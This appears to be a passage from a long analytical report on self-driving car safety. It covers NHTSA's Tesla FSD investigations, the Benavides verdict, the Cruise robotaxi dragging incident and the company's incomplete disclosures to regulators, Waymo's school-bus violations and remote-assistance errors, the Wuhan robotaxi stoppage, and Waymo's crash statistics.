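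Some Tesla owners have argued that faulty electronics can make their cars accelerate by themselves. In December 2026, NHTSA rejected a petition to investigate that theory in about 2.2 million Teslas after finding no evidence that the alleged flaw had caused the incidents it reviewed, according to *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (Lee-Jones, 2026). This finding makes the theory a less likely explanation for the Katy crash but doesn't rule it out.

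The Katy crash is also a reason to be careful with the word "engaged" in crash reports. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash that killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member. Tesla confirmed in its filing that its driver assistance was on but withheld other details. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes similar entries in federal records, also redacted. The Katy crash could also be recorded as "engaged", but without the pedal and steering data, the public cannot tell whether the software drove into something or the driver had overridden it.

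### NHTSA's investigations of Full Self-Driving

NHTSA, unlike the NTSB, can seek a recall. Its most advanced investigation of FSD is about poor visibility. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, which left FSD relying on cameras alone. It also added software to detect when glare, fog or dust was impairing the cameras and to warn the driver. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which this software may have failed. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the car gave no alert or gave one only immediately before impact.

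This failure makes supervision harder. Drivers who see the fog still cannot tell how much the cameras are missing, so they need the warning.

Tesla started work on an improved version in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know which cars had received it, and believed that gaps in Tesla's data could have led the company to under-report such crashes.

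In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million vehicles. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* explains that NHTSA must take this step before it can seek a recall. NHTSA (2026) said it would examine how well the updated software detects poor visibility and warns drivers. The upgrade does not mean NHTSA has found the cars defective, and in July Condon still described a recall as only a possibility.

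NHTSA opened another investigation in October 2025, this one into traffic violations. Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) reports that it initially covered 2.88 million cars and 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a Tesla using FSD entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. Poor visibility does not explain these six crashes, so a fix for glare and fog would probably not prevent similar ones.

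By autumn 2026, NHTSA was also examining Tesla's driverless cars. It opened an audit of how Tesla certified that a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October it began assessing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petition cites no crashes or injuries.

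### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami had to divide the blame for an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, between the driver and the car's design. George McGee was driving a Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler Level 2 system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light, went through a junction where the road ended, and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was seriously injured.

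Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault. He had kept his foot on the accelerator, overriding the cruise control, while he looked for his phone. He had already settled with the plaintiffs, who agreed that he had driven carelessly. But they argued that Tesla had let Autopilot operate on a road it was not designed for, had monitored drivers poorly, and had encouraged people to trust the system too much. In 2017, the NTSB had already urged Tesla and other manufacturers to stop their systems from working in unsuitable conditions.

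The jury found that Autopilot had a defective design and that Tesla had failed to warn adequately of its dangers. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, and set the compensation for the victims' losses at $129 million. Tesla was liable only for its own share of that sum:

0.33 × $129 million = about $43 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Most of that total therefore reflected the jury's view of Tesla's conduct rather than the company's share of the fault for the crash.

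Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

The verdict shows that an American jury can hold a manufacturer liable even when the driver was negligent and had a foot on the accelerator. It does not bind other juries, and two in California had sided with Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023. The override in Katy will help Tesla's defence if Avila's family sues, but the company would still have to answer any claim that its design or marketing contributed to what the driver did.

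## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian

A Level 4 car has no driver to get out and check after a crash, so its software determines what the car does next. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a Nissan driven by a human hit a woman on a crossing and threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, but its software then wrongly moved it forward with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

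Most of the public evidence comes from investigators Cruise hired. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, Cruise (2024) released a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with officials and a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024), an automated-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timelines from both documents in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and judged the car's design much more harshly than those investigators did.

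### The collision, second by second

The woman stepped onto the crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal, just after the two cars started moving on a green light. She walked across the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | Woman steps onto the crossing | 5.5 mph |
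| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in front of the Nissan | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane; the robotaxi is about 6.5 metres short of where it will hit her | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | Robotaxi's software orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
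| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| +1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | It starts to pull over | Rising to 7.7 mph |
| +5.8 | It detects a mismatch between its wheels and begins to stop | Slowing |
| +8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres | 0 |

The first stop lasted about a twentieth of a second.

### Whether the first impact was avoidable

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided the woman. It assumed that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop. Those figures make it a closer call than the conclusion suggests. The robotaxi travelled about 23 metres between the Nissan's impact and its own. At 17.6 mph, or 7.9 metres per second, a driver who reacted to the Nissan's impact in 2 seconds and then braked evenly to a stop in 1.1 seconds would have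 covered:

7.9 × 2 + ½ × 7.9 × 1.1 = about 20 metres

That driver would have stopped just short of her, while a driver who took 3 seconds to react would have hit her before braking.

Software ought to react faster than the robotaxi did. Exponent calculated that it could have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had ordered braking at least 0.78 seconds before the collision. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before the collision, so waiting for her to land left no time to spare. But the Nissan had hit her two seconds before she landed, in full view of the robotaxi's cameras, and slowing down then would have left plenty of room. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's statement that the crash might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact.

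Koopman also criticises what the robotaxi did before the Nissan hit the woman. During the 2.6 seconds she was in its lane, the robotaxi sped up by 8 mph because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was right, but Koopman thinks the acceleration may have broken a California rule on approaching pedestrians at crossings. The rule requires drivers to slow down or take any other action needed for safety, so a violation isn't certain. Even if the acceleration was legal, a slower robotaxi would have had more time to react when the Nissan hit her.

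### How the software lost her

The robotaxi's software had correctly identified the woman as a pedestrian and had been tracking her for about 35 seconds when the Nissan hit her. It checked whether her path or the Nissan's would cross the robotaxi's, but not whether the two might collide with each other, although their predicted paths had indicated a collision for almost two seconds.

The robotaxi's tracking of the pedestrian became intermittent within a second of the Nissan hitting her, as she tumbled over the Nissan's bonnet and roof. The software last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The robotaxi braked only because it detected something in the road ahead.

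According to Exponent, the car would have done the same thing next even if it had recognised her as a person, because after a collision Cruise's software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. The software's mistake about her position did affect what the car did. To work out which side of the car had been hit, the software used the object's tracked position just before impact. By then the car's lidars, sensors that measure distance with laser light, could clearly detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

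Under Cruise's rules, this side impact required the car to pull over into the outermost lane, rather than make an emergency stop and stay put as it would after a frontal impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, but Cruise's map had the edge of that lane mislabelled, so the software rejected the spot and the car drove on. If either the tracked position or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed still.

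Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman takes this as a reason to look for design weaknesses as well as defects. ISO 21448, the carmakers' standard on harm that occurs without a fault, has the same purpose. Like the bottling plant's forklift, Cruise's car followed its rules but had the wrong information about where a person was.

### Why pulling over did the harm

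The software pulled the car over to reach a minimal risk condition, its safe state. Pulling over makes sense when a sensor fails, because a car parked at the kerb is less likely to be hit than one blocking a lane. But after a collision, moving is safe only if nobody is under the car or against it, and the software had no reliable way to check. In STPA's terms, the command to pull over was unsafe because of the conditions in which the software gave it.

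A careful human driver would have done better. Exponent says that an alert driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on.

The robotaxi's left-hand camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. About two seconds into the pull-over, a front wheel began to spin because her body was resisting the car's movement. The car stopped because one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a vehicle malfunction. Otherwise it could have kept going for up to 30 metres.

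Remote assistance came too late to prevent the dragging. Contractors in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. According to notes of a later interview, one contractor said you could "see and hear the bumps". Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for their advice. Nobody on the remote team appears to have called the emergency services, but a bystander did.

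A robotaxi that stops and waits blocks traffic. Cruise had already faced public anger over stranded cars and interference with fire crews, and Koopman suspects that this pressure influenced the design. On a city street with a 25 mph limit, a short wait after hitting an unidentified object seems well justified. The choice would be harder on a motorway, where another vehicle might hit the stopped car at speed.

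Koopman also thinks Cruise took human safety drivers out of its cars too early. A safety driver could have prevented the dragging, and might have slowed down on seeing the woman stranded in the next lane.

### What Cruise knew and what it said

Cruise had evidence of the dragging from the start. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood and noticed skin on the road two to three car lengths behind the robotaxi. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer posted in the company's emergency chat channel that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time Cruise briefed regulators later that morning.

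The company's leaders were preoccupied with news reports that blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. That was a fair complaint, but it shaped what Cruise told almost everyone on 3 October:

| Audience | What Cruise showed or offered | Did they discuss the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | A 21-second video that left out the dragging | No |
| NHTSA | A video that kept cutting out, then the full video that afternoon | No |
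| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed | No |
| Public Utilities Commission | Disputed offer to play the video | No |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, several times | Yes, after officials asked |

Cruise's press team told reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The team did not know about the dragging when it drafted that statement. Senior leaders then learned of the dragging but decided not to correct the public account, and the team kept giving reporters the statement into the afternoon. Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October, after a local politician disclosed it.

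Cruise planned to play the video for regulators and wait for questions. Notes from a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing called the car's second movement the "biggest issue", but nobody raised it when internet problems cut the video out. When the video played properly at the meeting with city officials, one of them soon asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath.

Whether Cruise showed the California DMV the full video at their meeting remains in dispute. The DMV said the footage it saw ended at the car's first stop and that it learned of the second movement from another agency, which Bloomberg News identified as NHTSA. All but one of the Cruise participants whom Quinn Emanuel interviewed said they had shown the full video, though with technical problems. A forensic check of the presenter's computer could not settle the question. Even if the video played to the end, Cruise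 should have told the DMV that its car had dragged someone.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and found no proof that anyone had set out to deceive them. It reasoned that if Cruise had been trying to hide the dragging from the DMV, it would hardly have sent NHTSA the full video the same day. This is a fair point about the meetings, but the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the regulators.

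The written reports look worse, because NHTSA's rules required Cruise to describe events before, during and after the crash, yet its first two reports left out the dragging. The paralegal who wrote both said he did not know about the dragging. But Koopman points to internal messages in which the deputy general counsel and the communications director approved the wording of the first report. The deputy general counsel had been at the preparatory meeting that morning.

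In November 2024, Cruise admitted to more than its own investigators had concluded. The company accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California.

### The recall, the permits and the penalties

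The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it. Vogt called the crash an "edge case". It was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. But the rarity of such crashes was a weak reason to keep the fleet on the road, because every driverless car in it could respond to a similar collision in the same way.

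The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later. Koopman argues that the failure to disclose the dragging, more than the crash itself, eventually shut down Cruise's operations. The suspension order only partly supports this, because the DMV accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information but also doubted that the cars could respond safely when a pedestrian was involved. Full disclosure might have preserved some trust, but it would not have resolved that doubt about the cars.

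In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) attributes the dragging to the collision-detection software, which mistook the impact for a side collision, and says that with an update the car would have stayed where it was. This account is accurate but omits the map error, the lost tracking and the failure to anticipate the Nissan's collision. An update to collision detection could prevent another dragging without making the first impact less likely. After the recall, NHTSA closed its preliminary investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, which had also covered reports of cars encroaching on people in crossings. The recall did not address those reports.

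Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) cites a news report that Cruise paid the injured woman more than $8 million. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million for its incomplete reports. In the criminal case, Cruise paid $500,000 under a three-year agreement that let it avoid prosecution if it kept to the terms (Claims Journal, 2024).

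Cruise resumed supervised driving in May 2024, but its robotaxi service never recovered. That December, General Motors stopped funding the business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. The crash had kept Cruise from operating driverless cars in California for more than a year, but it was not the only reason for the closure.

### Lessons adopted since

The clearest technical lesson is that a car should stay still after a collision until it has accounted for everyone nearby, including anyone underneath. Cruise's update partly applied this lesson by keeping the car still after a crash like the one in San Francisco. In January 2024, the company offered the Public Utilities Commission $75,000 and more detailed data on collisions and on stops made to reach a minimal risk condition.

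A California law in force since July 2026 requires a voice link between emergency responders and a driverless car company's remote staff, and lets police issue notices when a driverless car breaks traffic law. The voice link would not have prevented the dragging. Cruise's car already had one, and responders used it several minutes after the dragging had ended to ask the remote team to keep the car still.

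It is harder to tell whether competitors changed how their cars respond to a collision, because companies publish little about the rules their software follows afterward. Even Exponent's published analysis blacks out much of its description of how Cruise's software chose between stopping and pulling over.

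## Waymo robotaxis that passed stopped school buses

Two years after Cruise's car drove on when it should have stayed still, Waymo's robotaxis began doing something similar near school buses, though they hit no one. When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a small stop sign hinged to its side. Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped, since a child may step out from in front of the bus. Waymo's cars often stopped, then drove off too early.

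### One video in Atlanta, 19 violations in Austin

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo with no safety driver came out of a side street in Atlanta, on the right side of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then turned right to clear the corner of the bus, turned left across the front and drove down its full left side. It passed close to students who were getting off. A local television station aired a video of the incident.

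NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October based on that one video. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo's robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The city's school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who did this, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By 20 November 2025, the district had recorded 19 violations by Waymo's cars since the start of the school year. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* quotes the district's average of 1.5 violations a week. Wessling's *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (2025) reports that in one case, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still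 in the road.

Atlanta's schools recorded only six violations, but Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that reports there depended on somebody happening to see the car. The low count therefore doesn't show that the cars behaved better in Atlanta. Waymo's cars could also have passed stopped school buses in other cities without anyone outside the company knowing.

### The cause and the recall

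Waymo explained why its cars passed stopped school buses in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released a version that predicted other road users' behaviour in a new way, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. After the update, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way.

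The rule about priority vehicles had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. It did so only in combination with the new predictions, which is the kind of interaction STPA is meant to find.

Waymo's engineers found the problem in October. On 30 October a safety committee approved a hotfix (a correction released outside the normal schedule), and Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. According to Waymo, the new software gave staying still for a bus's signals priority over getting out of the bus's way. The software might still wrongly calculate that the car is in the bus's way.

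A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a report with NHTSA identifying the affected vehicles, the defect and the remedy. Owners normally get a letter and then visit a dealer or accept a download. Waymo owns all its cars, so it had no other owners to notify. When its Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, all 3,067 cars had been running the new software for two weeks.

The recall therefore changed nothing on the road, but it created a public account of the defect and a remedy whose adequacy NHTSA could later question. The agency had also been pressing for a recall. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an email of 24 November, Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it planned to file one.

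### The request to suspend service

On 5 November, Waymo wrote to the Austin school district that software updates were in place, but the installation began that day and took until 17 November. The district then recorded five more violations, and on 20 November its lawyers demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Some of the cars in those five violations may not have had the update yet. If so, Waymo's letter was premature, and the violations are weak evidence that the fix had failed. Atlanta's school district also asked Waymo to stop offering rides at the start and end of the school day, according to Education Week (2026).

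Waymo refused. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company believed its updates were sufficient and that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. It also pointed out that there had been no collisions.

There is a case for the refusal, because a suspension would make children safer only if Waymo's cars were worse than the drivers who replaced them. The district wanted Waymo off the road for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours, and many of the passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead. Drivers in Austin pass stopped school buses a little over 7,000 times a year.

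The district's figures allow a rough check. Half a school year should bring about 3,500 violations by all drivers, and Waymo's count had reached 24 by mid-January:

24 ÷ 3,500 = about 0.7%

If Waymo's cars made up 0.7% of the traffic that Austin's school buses met, they passed stopped buses at the same rate as the average driver, and a smaller share would mean a higher rate. Their share was probably well below 0.7%, because Waymo's roughly 3,000 cars were spread over five metropolitan areas, although a robotaxi spends more of the day on the road than a private car does. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers.

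Waymo's claim was about its updated software, but the later figures give it little support. Five of the 24 violations came after the district's letter of 20 November. Allowing for holidays, that period had about five weeks of school, and all drivers together would have committed roughly 1,000 violations in that time. Waymo's share would still be about 0.5%. Waymo's recall report says the Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass buses, but it gives no rates.

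Waymo also had options short of a suspension. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers back in the cars, or using bus positions from online tracking apps to keep the cars away from stops. The company has since accepted restrictions for other defects. After its cars drove into standing water, it tightened its weather limits while it worked on a remedy, according to NHTSA (2026). It also restricted motorway driving because its cars could enter closed construction zones, according to another NHTSA recall notice. A known problem around children arguably deserved at least as much caution.

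### The morning of 12 January

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the violations that followed the recall. At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has two through lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no divider.

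An empty Waymo approaching from the opposite direction, in the through lane nearer the middle of the road, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo. The Waymo sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle went by in the lane to the Waymo's right. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended, and the vehicle behind the Waymo followed.

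Six vehicles, including the Waymo, had passed the bus, and none crashed. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not determined a probable cause. Shepardson (2026) reported in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing vehicles prompted the Waymo to send its question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events.

This violation doesn't look like the ones Waymo had described in its recall report. The car stopped and apparently waited until a person gave it a wrong answer. If the car moved because of that answer, correcting the rule about priority vehicles could not have prevented the violation.

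NHTSA had already asked Waymo what part remote assistants played around school buses, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent less than six weeks before the incident. It also asked what criteria the assistants or the software used to decide that a car could proceed. Waymo's answers were due on 20 January, eight days after the incident.

### What a remote assistant decides

By SAE International's definitions, the software was driving on East Oltorf Street and the assistant, 1,000 miles away in Michigan, only advised it. But that distinction means little if the software acts on whatever answer it receives, and here the assistant's one-word answer seems to have determined what the car did.

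The NTSB has not said what the assistant could see, how long the answer took or how many other cars the assistant was helping. Any of these could lead to a wrong answer.

The view may have been poor. Two lanes separated the Waymo from the bus, and the first three vehicles drove through one of them, passing between the Waymo's cameras and the stop arms. Strobing lights are also dark for part of each cycle, so they can look switched off in frozen or jerky video.

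Delay can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. If a bus puts out its stop arms a second after the assistant looks at the scene, a "no" that was true when the assistant chose it will be false by the time the car acts on it. An outdated "yes" does much less harm, because the car only waits longer than it needs to.

Workload makes delays longer, and the effect is steeper than one might expect. In the simplest model of a queue, with one assistant and requests that arrive at random, the average wait before the assistant gets to a request is:

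wait = answering time × u ÷ (1 − u)

Here u is the share of the time that the assistant is busy. Suppose each answer takes 20 seconds on average. If the assistant is busy 80% of the time, cars wait 80 seconds. If requests go up by an eighth, the assistant is busy 90% of the time and the wait rises to three minutes. A growing queue also pressures assistants to answer before they have looked properly.

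A wrong "no" is much worse than a wrong "yes", so the software could treat the two answers differently. It could keep the car stopped after a "yes", and after a "no" let it go only if the car's sensors detected no flashing lights or stop arm, or if a second assistant agreed. Some cars would then wait a while in front of parked buses, but that seems a minor drawback.

### Testing the fix, and the case in late 2026

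Waymo said in its recall report that it had successfully validated the hotfix before installing it, but did not say how. For later testing in early December, the Austin district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours. Waymo said it used the session to collect data on light patterns and conditions, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed.

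A session like that is useful for finding faults but cannot show that they are rare. If a car behaves correctly in n encounters out of n, the usual 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. Suppose the cars managed an encounter every two minutes, or 120 in four hours, without a mistake. The true failure rate could still be as high as:

3 ÷ 120 = 2.5%, or one encounter in 40

To show that the rate was below one in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation, including some in traffic, in bad light and with vehicles in the way. Simulations can supply that many encounters, but they must reproduce whatever conditions caused the car's error.

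Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but the school bus defect came with the August software release. Koopman had warned that if the behaviour was new, the earlier miles were driven on different software and did not predict how safe the new version would be around buses. Waymo's account of the cause supports his point. Replaying recorded school bus encounters against every new release before it goes on the road would be a sensible precaution.

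The hotfix may also have fallen short because it addressed only one cause. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the defect, while the district had recorded 19 violations. Police may not have issued citations for the other seven, or those violations may have had other causes. The January incident suggests that the robotaxis passed buses for more than one reason.

Another Waymo passed an Austin school bus on a special-needs route on 14 January. The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January. It later added a violation from 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. The agency is separately examining a crash in Santa Monica, California, where a Waymo struck a child near a school on 23 January.

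In November 2026, NHTSA replaced its original inquiry with a recall query, which examines whether a remedy worked and covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. The period after the fix was much longer than the period before it, which lasted about two months, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if the rate had dropped. The public can't work out the rate because NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

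Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires a camera or a witness. NHTSA's query could lead the agency to seek a new or wider recall. The NTSB has not yet published its conclusions.

Waymo's cars have also failed to follow other temporary instructions to stop or keep out. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes two recalls in late November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. The other was for cars that entered closed motorway lanes, which happened eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. In one incident, a Waymo used the hard shoulder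 to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California banned the cars from its motorways, and Waymo then stopped using motorways nationwide.

### When many cars stop at once

Besides passing stopped school buses, robotaxis can cause trouble by stopping in traffic, especially when one problem affects a whole fleet. In December 2025 a major power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped and blocked other traffic. Human drivers can take turns at a junction where the lights are out. If robotaxis request remote help instead, a power cut can lead dozens of them to send requests within minutes, and the queue grows as long as requests arrive faster than staff can answer them.

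A larger stoppage occurred in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. Between 80 and 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, halted on the city's ring roads and other main routes, according to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news report. Several other vehicles hit them from behind. Police reported no injuries, according to AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu.

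凤凰网科技 attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud computers. The cars then entered their minimal risk condition, which meant stopping where they were. On an elevated road, this left passengers in live traffic, some for well over an hour, though it might be reasonable for one car on a quiet street. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) reports that some people could not open the doors and others were too frightened to get out. The emergency button and the phone in the back seat did not bring effective help.

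An average failure rate doesn't show the risk that many cars will fail at once. Suppose each car in a fleet of 100 has a one-in-1,000 chance of stalling on a given evening, independently of the others. About one evening in ten, a single car will block a lane. Now suppose the cars stall only when a shared connection fails, which happens one evening in 1,000 and stops all 100 at once. The average is 0.1 stalled cars an evening in both cases.

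In Wuhan, traffic police had to free trapped passengers. A stalled car can also block ambulances and fire engines, and it has no driver to move it out of the way. California now requires a voice link between emergency responders and remote staff. This would help with a single stranded car, but much less if the remote staff were overwhelmed or the network carrying the call had also failed.

Baidu suspended its Wuhan service, and most of the cars were still parked under covers in July. According to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026), China also suspended robotaxi permits for several months and restored them in July. A draft national standard completed in June would require a car to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance with its own onboard systems, which would include finding somewhere safer to stop than the middle of an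 elevated road.

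## Whether Waymo's robotaxis injure fewer people than human drivers

Waymo's robotaxis have had trouble with school buses and closed motorway lanes, but on ordinary city streets they have a much lower injury rate than human drivers. They have now driven far enough to make this comparison for injuries, but the evidence about deaths is weaker.

Waymo publishes its crash record on a web page that it updates every few months. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their number of crashes with the number it would expect if people had driven the same distance in the same places.

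| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's headline figures are percentages and differences, but the number of crashes can be calculated from them. If 55 fewer serious crashes is a reduction of 94.8%, human drivers would have had about 58 (55 ÷ 0.948) and Waymo's cars had three. The rates for individual cities are consistent with that total, and imply one serious crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none elsewhere.

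The method comes from peer-reviewed research by Waymo's own staff. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered the first 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo's March update (2026) put the reduction at 92% after 170 million miles, and its June update (2026) put it at 94% after 220 million. These totals are cumulative, so each includes the crashes in the one before.

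### How Waymo estimates the human crash rate

Waymo bases its human benchmark on police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes motorways, where its cars have driven relatively little.

It then divides the number of vehicles in crashes, not the number of crashes, by the miles driven. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has been in one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi company's mileage covers only its own cars, so its crash rate is calculated like the second figure. Comparing it with the first would make an average fleet look twice as dangerous as it was.

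Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate to give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If they do 30% of their driving downtown, their average for the city is 3.2. If robotaxis do 80% of their driving downtown, their crash rate should be compared with a human rate of 5.2.

Finally, Waymo raises the human rate for all injuries because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make the same adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those two comparisons probably understate the reduction slightly.

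The figures for both Waymo's cars and human drivers include crashes regardless of who was at fault. In July 2026 a car in Los Angeles hit a woman pushing a cart across the street, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). Under Waymo's rules, a crash like this counts against its cars at the level of the worst injury to anyone involved. Because fault doesn't matter, the count also includes crashes in which a robotaxi stops without good reason and someone rear-ends it.

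### How certain the 95% is

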